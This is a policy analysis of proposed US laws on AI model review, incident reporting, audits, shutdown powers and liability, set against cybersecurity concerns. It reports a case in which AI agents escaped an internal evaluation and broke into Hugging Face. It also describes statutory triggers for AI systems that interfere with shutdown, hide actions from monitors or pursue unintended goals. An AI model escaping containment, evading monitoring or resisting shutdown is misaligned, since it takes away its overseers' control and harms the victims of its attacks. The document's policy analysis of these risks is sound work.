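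Cloud providers risk more than agencies do by not complying. A provider that ignores FedRAMP's rules could lose its certification in March, while an agency that ignores CISA's directive keeps its systems but has to explain itself. CISA could hardly use fines to make agencies comply, because the money would come from the same budget that pays for patching.

CISA's view of compliance is also incomplete. Its scans run from outside an agency's network and cannot detect flaws visible only from inside. For those, CISA relies on data that agencies send to a shared dashboard, so it misses anything an agency has not recorded.

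The directive requires CISA itself to keep the KEV catalog current, publish information on automation and impact for every CVE record, scan agencies' exposed systems and review the deadlines each fiscal year. Butera also offered help with forensic triage. If attackers exploited a widely used product, dozens of agencies could ask for that help in the same 72 hours.

AFCEA notes that the Trump administration has severely cut the budgets and staff of federal civilian agencies, and Smith reports concerns about ageing systems and staff shortages. Alex Stamos has argued for restaffing CISA, and BOD 26-04 strengthens his case because many of the directive's deadlines depend on how quickly CISA's analysts can assess each new flaw.

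## What would a law requiring review before release do?

Under a law requiring review, developers could no longer choose whether to show the government a model before releasing it. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November 2026, would also generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. It would allow 30 days for each review, or 60 with an extension. But those limits apply only to the review, so a developer that struggled to carry out a recommendation could wait much longer to release its model.

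### The American AI Security Act

The bill's sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee, according to MeriTalk. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

The Commerce Department would first write regulations for "covered foundation models", coordinating with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, New Jersey 101.5's report on Gottheimer's September announcement of the bill, describes the targets only as the most powerful models. Agencies normally have to publish a draft regulation and take comments, so developers and the public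 would probably learn more about the criteria than they have under the June order.

Before releasing a covered model, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. New Jersey 101.5's report calls this "full access", which could mean anything from a private account to a copy of the weights. The type of access matters because safeguards can hide how well a model can hack.

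The NSA would then look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The benchmark in the June order covers only the cyber abilities. The developer would generally have to implement any recommendations the NSA made before deployment. If the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could deploy without it.

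A developer would also need a review before deploying a model it had substantially modified. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards, show why "substantially modified" will be hard to define. Lifting a safeguard can make a model much more useful to an attacker without further training, and a definition limited to changes in the model itself would not cover that. But including every safeguard change could require a new review each time a developer adjusted a filter.

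Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 reports whether the bill includes penalties, allows appeals or covers open-weight models. A developer that objected to a recommendation could probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress exempted these reviews as it did most export-control decisions. However, judges often defer to agencies on national security, and the model could stop being competitive before the lawsuit ended.

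If the bill covers open-weight models, the NSA would have fewer useful measures to recommend for them. It could advise the developer of a closed model to strengthen its filters or limit who gets access. People who download an open-weight model can remove its filters, so the NSA might have to recommend delaying publication or not publishing.

### One model under the bill and under the order

Suppose a developer offers the government a finished model on day 0. The developer wants to give the model to trusted partners as soon as possible and to the public a month later. For the table, suppose also that the developer agrees to the full 30 days of government access under the order.

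| | American AI Security Act | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The developer must give the NSA access | The developer may offer access or skip this stage |
| Days 1–30 | The NSA reviews the model | Officials examine the model |
| Day 30 | The developer can release the model unless the NSA has made recommendations or the review is extended | Trusted partners get the model |
| Days 31–60 | The review continues if extended | Partners use the model to find and fix flaws |
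| Day 60 | The developer can release the model unless the NSA has made recommendations | The public gets the model, if the developer keeps to its plan |
| After day 60 | The developer must implement any recommendations before release | The developer decides on any further delay |

Under the order, only the developer can delay the release, although officials could still use export controls or another existing power. Under the bill, the government could delay the release for up to 60 days for a review, then for as long as the developer needed to carry out the recommendations.

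The effect on defenders depends on whether giving a model to partners counts as releasing it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April 2026. If it had instead submitted the model to the NSA that day, and early access for partners had counted as release, the partners would have waited until 7 May, or until 6 June with an extension. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, so a 60-day wait could have used up between a quarter and a half of the partners' time to prepare. If only general release had counted, the partners could have started work on 7 April while the NSA reviewed the model.

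A developer could shorten the delay by submitting its model early. If its own safety tests took 45 days and the NSA started its review at the same time, a 30-day review would add no delay and a 60-day review would add 15 days. But the developer's tests might lead it to change the model so much that the NSA had to start again.

### Other proposals for compulsory testing

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would give the task of review to the Energy Department. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of advanced systems would have to send the department information before deployment, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025). The department's programme would track risks to civil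 liberties and labour protections as well as to national security.

As introduced, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that didn't take part in the required review could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Over a year, the minimum fine would come to $365 million, which is 73% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million but less than 1% for a company with $50 billion. For the larger company, the ban on deployment would probably matter more.

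The developer would have to take part in the department's tests, but could still sell a model that proved alarmingly good at hacking. According to Congress Docket's summary of the bill, the programme is meant to give Congress test data on which to base later regulation. The bill would therefore do less than Gottheimer's to stop a dangerous release, but it would also give officials less power to abuse.

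The bill, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer. So an American company that reworked a large Chinese open-weight model and offered it to customers might have to take part, even if the original developer never did.

Anthropic has proposed a third approach in a draft bill it shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft. Developers would test their own models, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review both the developers and the models. The government could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge.

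| | American AI Security Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews** | NSA, under Commerce rules | Energy Department | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce |
| **Trigger** | Release, or deployment after a substantial modification | Deployment of an advanced system | Regular reviews of the largest developers and their models |
| **What can stop deployment** | Failure to implement NSA recommendations | Failure to take part | A federal judge's order |

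Other lawmakers' proposals are less specific about testing or still being drafted. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), which doesn't describe the testing as compulsory. Bill text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would also set up an AI Risk Board within NIST, and CISA's director would choose some of its members. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

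The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the Act's definition of superintelligence includes several abilities, one of which is gaining unauthorised access to secured systems. The ban might already cover the models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range if any one of those abilities were enough to meet the definition, but it would cover far fewer systems if a model needed all of them.

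Some lawmakers don't want to make AI testing mandatory. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would set up voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified evaluations, much like those CAISI already has.

The idea of compulsory review also predates Mythos Preview. A December 2024 bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office and prohibited developers from deploying risky models, according to *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. The bill's sponsors introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it did not become law.

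### Refusal and competitive pressure

Rep. Josh Gottheimer's main argument is that a voluntary system works only with willing companies. On the day Trump signed the June order, he praised developers for working with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but warned that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

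No developer has publicly refused a review under the June framework, so the bill would not have changed any known case. Supporters of the voluntary system can also point out that officials have other ways to deal with a refusal, such as the export controls that Commerce used in June. But those controls had no published standard and also cut off defenders. A statute could at least specify in advance what a developer must provide and how long the government has to respond.

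Under the order, a company that offers 30 days of access may give a month's head start to a rival that offers none, so even a cooperative developer has a reason to withhold access. A compulsory rule would remove that reason by making both wait. Gottheimer's bill would only partly achieve this, because the NSA might need 30 days to review one company's model and 60 for another's. Two rivals that finished similar models on the same day could then launch a month apart, with the NSA in effect choosing which went first.

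Gottheimer also argues that private testers lack the security clearances to replace the government. Many do, but the government can grant clearances, and federally funded research centres already have cleared staff. The NSA's knowledge of secret attack methods is harder to replace. Without it, a tester may not realise that a model has independently worked out a technique that a foreign intelligence service uses.

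Much of the recent pressure for legislation comes from the summer's break-ins, but they are weaker evidence for this bill. In September, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders that voluntary reporting and internal evaluations were not enough. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that they cited the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had failed to notice for a week. The agents in that attack escaped from an internal test and used a model that OpenAI had not released, so the same accident could have happened even if OpenAI had fully complied with a rule requiring review before release.

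### Delay and the NSA's capacity

A two-month delay might be acceptable once a year but much less so for every update. If five developers each submitted four models a year, the NSA would have 20 reviews to do. It would have about two under way at any time if each took 30 days, or just over three if each took 60. If a broad definition of "substantial modification" raised the number to 100 a year, it would have eight to sixteen under way at once.

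The deadline protects developers from an agency that can't keep up, but it also allows models to be released without a completed review. If the NSA ran out of time to investigate properly, it would also have an incentive to issue a quick recommendation, such as restricting access to a short list of customers. Since the developer would generally have to follow it, a hasty recommendation could do more damage than a missed deadline.

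Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the NSA to give evidence for each recommendation and to say what would satisfy it. It could also limit reviews to changes that increase a model's dangerous abilities, though someone would have to run a quick test to identify them. Commerce's regulations would also need to specify when the 30 days begin. If they begin when the developer first submits a model, the rule would reward developers that sent documents late. If they begin when the NSA has everything it asked for, the NSA could postpone the start by asking for more.

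Reviewing a model before release doesn't fix the software it could attack. Gottheimer accepts this in part, since he wants CISA to have more staff and money to help hospitals and water systems defend themselves. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA for fiscal year 2027, $77 million more than the year before. Their plans include more than $60 million to fill critical jobs and at least $5 million for AI-assisted security testing at civilian agencies. If the NSA learned that a model could break into common hospital software, its warning would be more useful to hospitals that had help responding.

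### Candour and political misuse

Mandatory review could also lead companies to share less. Under the voluntary agreements, developers often give models with reduced safeguards to CAISI and work with its specialists on fixes. If the NSA could block a launch, a company would have a reason to provide only what the law requires, and perhaps to avoid running tests whose results it would have to hand over.

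Direct access to the model would partly solve this problem, because the NSA could run the missing test itself. But it would not fully replace the developer's help. Early access helped CAISI find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and testers without such help may miss more. Congress could keep CAISI's agreements alongside the compulsory review, so that developers could still consult an agency that couldn't stop their launch. They might not trust that arrangement, though, if CAISI passed its findings to the NSA.

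An administration could also use the same binding power to punish a company. Officials might take the full 60 days to review a model from a company that criticizes the administration but finish early for one that supports it, or recommend a change that would be especially expensive for one developer. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because reviews would probably involve classified methods.

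The best reply is that officials can already pressure developers with fewer limits than such a law could set. The export controls on Anthropic had no deadline, and the request to restrict GPT-5.6 rested on no publicly known legal order. A law with deadlines, written reasons and review by a judge would be an improvement if it replaced these methods. But if Congress added the NSA review to existing powers, a model could pass the review and still be subject to an export-control letter the next day.

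The NSA's interest in hacking foreign networks makes the choice of reviewing agency more sensitive. The June order requires its framework to limit what the government may do with models that developers share voluntarily. A compulsory system would need a limit at least as strict, because developers could no longer protect themselves by refusing to take part. Congress could bar the NSA from using an unreleased model for intelligence operations and require it to tell software makers about any flaws it finds during a review.

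### Models beyond American control

A US law would have little effect on developers in other countries that release open-weight models. One such model, Kimi K3, was already able to attack small, weakly defended company networks in July. American companies would have to wait for the NSA to review their models before release, while their Chinese competitors would not.

This objection is less serious while American models remain well ahead. A review of the strongest American model can give the government early warning of abilities that open-weight models may have a few months later, including models from developers that would never cooperate. But repeated delays could shrink the lead that makes this warning possible, especially if foreign developers kept releasing models at their usual pace.

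A separate Gottheimer bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This would reduce the government's dependence on those models, but a criminal could still download one and use it to attack a hospital.

### What developers and the White House want

Anthropic wants compulsory rules but would make it much harder for the government to block a release than Gottheimer would. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposed framework covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. To stop a release or restrict the use of a model, Commerce would have to convince a federal judge in Washington of a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than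 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading AI companies caused harm on that scale. The test concerns future harm, so a judge would not have to wait for a disaster, but Commerce might struggle to prove that an unreleased model posed such a risk. A hacking score alone probably wouldn't be enough. For example, AISI's Zero Energy results show that a model can break into one simulated network, but they don't establish that its release would soon cause a billion dollars of damage.

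The draft would also prohibit every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule after its dispute with Commerce in June, and in a high standard of proof. Still, requiring the government to go to court would protect other developers from the same treatment. The main weakness of this requirement is delay, since a judge might need days to understand evidence that an agency could act on immediately. An emergency hearing could shorten the delay, but only if the government already had the evidence when a developer was about to release its model.

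In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to monitor their safety practices. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same commitment. Embedded evaluators could notice problems during training or an internal test, long before a review like the NSA's would begin. But these commitments are voluntary, so a company could end them.

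OpenAI has been wary of government control over individual releases and did not want the process used for GPT-5.6 to become the long-term default. But the company was working with officials on a repeatable process, so it might accept a mandatory review with published criteria and fixed deadlines.

Support for slowing down is broader than support for any particular bill. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Earlier, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office used the letter to argue for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), but signing it did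 not commit anyone to an NSA review.

Independent advocates disagree about what they would accept in exchange for federal rules. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier models, but judged it harmful overall as written because it would override too many state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would also override some state rules, so it could face the same criticism even from people who want compulsory testing.

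The White House prefers voluntary cooperation. On 14 September, Trump dismissed the executives' calls for regulation and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". A day earlier, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said Congress could not rush AI legislation. If Trump vetoed a law requiring review next year, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each house to override him, and the new Democratic majorities are smaller than that.

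## What would laws on incident reporting, audits, shutdown and liability add?

Two House bills would give the government new powers over frontier models but, unlike the American AI Security Act, would not require a review before each release. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report serious incidents and pay outsiders to check their safety work. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the ability to shut down their systems. Both bills would let officials order a shutdown in an emergency. Narrower bills deal with voluntary standards, notice to Congress and lawsuits over hacking.

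None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. They mostly concern what an AI model does, so they would do little about the flaws it finds in other people's software.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, Crowell & Moring reported. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages.

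The sponsors' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and each tier adds duties to those of the one before.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
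| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an annual auditor; register with Commerce; report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its precautions continuously |

The risk framework explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, whether to release it or use it internally, how to protect its weights and how to respond to incidents. Commerce would set minimum requirements.

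The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the company's precautions are adequate. Suppose a framework promises two days of hacking tests for each model. A company that runs the tests would pass the audit even if two days is far too short, but the verifier could recommend a longer test. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the company would have 14 days to describe its response. The bill has no specific penalty for rejecting a recommendation. But if the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

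Precautions are adequate under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a $10 billion cyberattack, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If its expected benefits are $2 billion, its precautions are adequate, even if hospitals bear the loss and software companies get the benefits. In practice, nobody could estimate the expected loss or the expected benefits very precisely.

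The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out a lot of ordinary crime. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If a model helped 1,000 criminals steal $5 million each in separate attacks, they would take $5 billion in total, but no single attack would come close to the threshold. If AI makes flaws easier to find, many small attacks seem at least as likely as one enormous attack.

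Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, most of these duties would take time to begin. If it became law on 1 January 2027, large developers would have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of Commerce licensing the first one, so their deadline would probably fall in mid-2028 or later.

Commerce would also need a new office to run the system. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the office would be unprepared and underpowered. It also points out that officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

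### Commerce's emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. The order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

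If Commerce serves a provisional order on day 0 and the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, Commerce must decide by day 40. The provisional order ends on day 45 unless a final order has replaced it. If Commerce issues a final order on day 40, the restriction can continue until day 130 without renewal.

Before a final order, the developer could bring only a constitutional claim in court. The June export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length could end before a judge reviewed the evidence. The developer would still be better informed than Anthropic was in June, because Commerce would have to explain the basis for the order, state what would end it and, at a hearing, share the information it had relied on. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days.

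LawAI, a legal research group, argues that Congress should urgently stop officials from using poorly suited powers to restrict models without due process. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still restrict models by citing another reason, such as the foreign-intelligence risk in Commerce's June letter.

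Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly worked with them, so someone who had independently downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it.

### A ceiling or a floor for state law

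As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

In the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, "new" could mean any duty beyond those in federal law, or only duties that states adopt later. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The sponsors therefore seem to have meant it to cover existing laws too, but a court would start with the text of the statute.

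Supporters want one national standard so that developers do not have to follow different rules in each state. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called the alternative a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under such a patchwork, a single incident could require several reports with different deadlines and definitions.

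Opponents of overriding state laws argue that states can respond to new dangers faster than Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft turned the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its limit on state law has no end date.

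Trahan has since moved toward Carson's position. On 19 November she released an outline that would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, Broadband Breakfast reported. A week later, she had not released bill text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe the other main changes.

| | Introduced bill, July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker state laws** | Overridden in the three areas | Overridden |
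| **More protective state laws** | Overridden in the three areas | Kept |
| **Incident reporting** | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Expanded |
| **AI systems that help build new models** | No separate rule | Disclosure and audits |
| **Obernolte's position** | Lead sponsor | Had not agreed to the changes |

California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A federal 72-hour rule would replace that deadline under both the July bill and the November outline. If another state required a report within 24 hours, the July bill would override that deadline, but the November outline would keep it.

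A harder case would be a state law with a 24-hour deadline that covered fewer kinds of incident than federal law. Courts would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time. Comparing each duty would preserve more state protection but also bring back some of the patchwork that Peters wants to avoid.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors' text would give CISA 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

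The bill has two main financial tests. The computing used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Using cloud prices prevents a company from avoiding the rules because it owns its chips and pays less for computing. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

Read literally, the revenue test could exempt the newest models. A company that released a model in March 2027 would have earned nothing from it in 2026, however capable it was. The company would be covered only if "such technology" also included its earlier models. The bill would require CISA to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, and CISA could fix this problem in those updates.

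A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. An incident would be covered if unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It would also be covered, even without proof of harm, if a system interferes with a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

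If the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, found that a covered incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. It would first consult Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit immediately, so it could reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

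However, Homeland Security could not issue an order under the Kill Switch Act until an event had met the Act's definition of an incident. If a test showed that a new model could disable a power grid, Commerce might be able to act under the FRONTIER Act before anyone used the model that way.

Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. If a company's system brought in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, even the smaller fine could exceed its revenue. At $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the larger fine would take about 15% of revenue, and the company could still profit by keeping the system online.

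Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But a shutdown could hurt defenders. A hospital that used the model to monitor its network could lose that protection during an attack. When writing its rules, CISA would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier model.

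### The Hugging Face breach under both bills

When Lieu and Moran announced their bill, they cited the Hugging Face breach, which involved OpenAI's models, as an example of the danger. But their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI identified its models' involvement, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The timing may explain why the bill fits the breach poorly.

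The Kill Switch Act might not cover the breach. The main obstacle is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. The bill also applies to systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models in the breach was unreleased. The agent also used a version of GPT, OpenAI's main model family, which might still qualify if it met the bill's financial tests.

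Homeland Security could argue that the exception no longer applied once the agents broke out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define separately. Either argument could succeed, but Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exception to events that stay inside the test environment.

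The FRONTIER Act fits better. It covers models in development and internal use, so an unreleased model could qualify if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Its list of reportable incidents includes "loss of control", whether or not it causes harm. The Act exempts certain tests from the provision on models that deceive their developers, but not from the one on loss of control.

*Congress moves at tech pace* concludes, though its author is not a lawyer, that the bill would require a report whenever a model breaks out of its test environment. That is probably right, although the bill does not define loss of control. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor of the bill, called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

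| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Unreleased model** | Covered if large enough | Probably not covered by itself |
| **Breach that began in a test** | Probably reportable as loss of control | Unclear |
| **Latest date for a report** | 24 July | 5 August, if covered |
| **Emergency order** | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk | Possible, if covered |

The dates in the table assume that both deadlines run from 21 July, when OpenAI identified its models' role. OpenAI announced the breach that day, so neither deadline would have sped up disclosure. OpenAI would not have broken the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule by failing to notice the attack for a week, because the 72 hours start only when the developer has enough facts to suspect an incident.

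The outside checks might have helped more. An auditor or verifier reviewing internal use could have found weak isolation around OpenAI's tests before the attack. Afterward, Commerce could have ordered an extra assessment.

The FRONTIER Act might not bring all the openness Houchin hopes for. Incident reports would go to Commerce confidentially, and Congress would receive only anonymous, combined information each year. The act also would not require OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. A direct warning would matter more to a victim than a report to Commerce, because the victim has to find and remove the intruder.

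### Standards, notices and lawsuits

Representative Deborah Ross's AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would make it easier to report and track AI flaws voluntarily. It appears to mainly address flaws in AI systems themselves, such as a way around a model's safeguards, rather than flaws that AI models find in other software, such as a web browser.

Two bills would have NIST write standards. One of them, Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act, calls for standards on using AI agents securely, with several layers of security in case one layer fails. If companies followed such standards, an agent that escaped its test environment might still face a second barrier before reaching the internet.

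The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced on 22 October, would convene AI companies and infrastructure operators to write voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence. MeriTalk reports that NIST would have 180 days to set up this group and another year to publish the standards. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, operators might not see the standards until mid-2028. The bill would also have NIST and industry write standards against "distillation attacks", in which outsiders extract an advanced model's abilities, but it sets no deadline for them.

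Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. Commerce would decide which models the act covers and would have to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Congress would therefore hear about individual events much sooner than through the FRONTIER Act's annual summaries. A developer might have to report that its model was unusually good at finding software flaws without having to hand over the flaws themselves.

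The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking incidents. Hacking victims can already sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but, like prosecutors, they have trouble proving intent when nobody meant the agent to attack. A new right to sue could help a company in Hugging Face's position recover its losses and give developers a financial reason to isolate their tests properly.

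The effect of a liability law would depend largely on its standard of fault. If a victim had to prove only that a developer's agent broke in, the developer could have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. A victim who also had to prove carelessness would need records that only the developer has. Developers might also respond to a broad law by denying independent security researchers access to capable models, because a researcher's mistake could lead to an expensive lawsuit.

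### Someone else's flaw

Suppose Anthropic's model finds another flaw in OpenBSD. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic might have to describe the model's hacking risks in its public report, but it would not have to tell OpenBSD about the flaw. The Kill Switch Act would not require that disclosure either. Published summaries of the narrower bills mention no such requirement, and reporting under the flaw-reporting bill would be voluntary. OpenBSD would have no new duty to write a patch.

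The FRONTIER Act could create a duty indirectly. A large developer would have to follow its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. If Anthropic put its promise to disclose flaws within a set time into its framework, the government could probably enforce that promise. But the prospect of enforcement could discourage companies from including such promises unless Commerce required them.

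The liability bills would also put pressure on the owner of the attacking agent rather than the maker of the flawed software. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act expressly bars suits for negligent software design from being brought under it. A victim could try to sue the maker under contract or state law, but software licences often limit such claims.

Congress may have good reasons not to order every software maker to fix every flaw. An unpaid maintainer with 200 reports might abandon a project if each report carried a legal deadline. A narrower law could require AI developers to notify software makers of flaws promptly, require companies that sell software to fix serious flaws within a reasonable time, and exempt volunteers.

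### The 2022 incident-reporting law

Congress has already created a reporting duty for some victims of cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires covered operators to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours.

These duties do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations. It missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and set a new target of May 2026. An operator should check whether the rule is in force before relying on the reporting deadlines or the proposed definitions.

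The law applies after an attack, whether or not the attacker used AI. For example, if someone exploited an AI-discovered flaw to shut down a water utility, the utility would report the incident and describe the flaw, if known. CISA could then warn other utilities and add the flaw to the KEV catalog. The AI developer would have to report only if it was also a covered victim, and nobody would have to report a flaw that had not yet caused an incident.

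In the Hugging Face case, any duty to report under the 2022 law would have fallen on Hugging Face, as the victim. With the FRONTIER Act, one attack could therefore produce two reports, one from the victim to CISA and one from the developer to Commerce. Having both would be useful if the agencies compared them, since the victim knows what the intruder touched and the developer has the agent's records.

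### Prospects in this Congress and the next

Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. He called it "a common sense idea" that Congress could enact in the lame-duck session after the election, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act also make that bill less likely to pass quickly, because her co-author has not accepted them.

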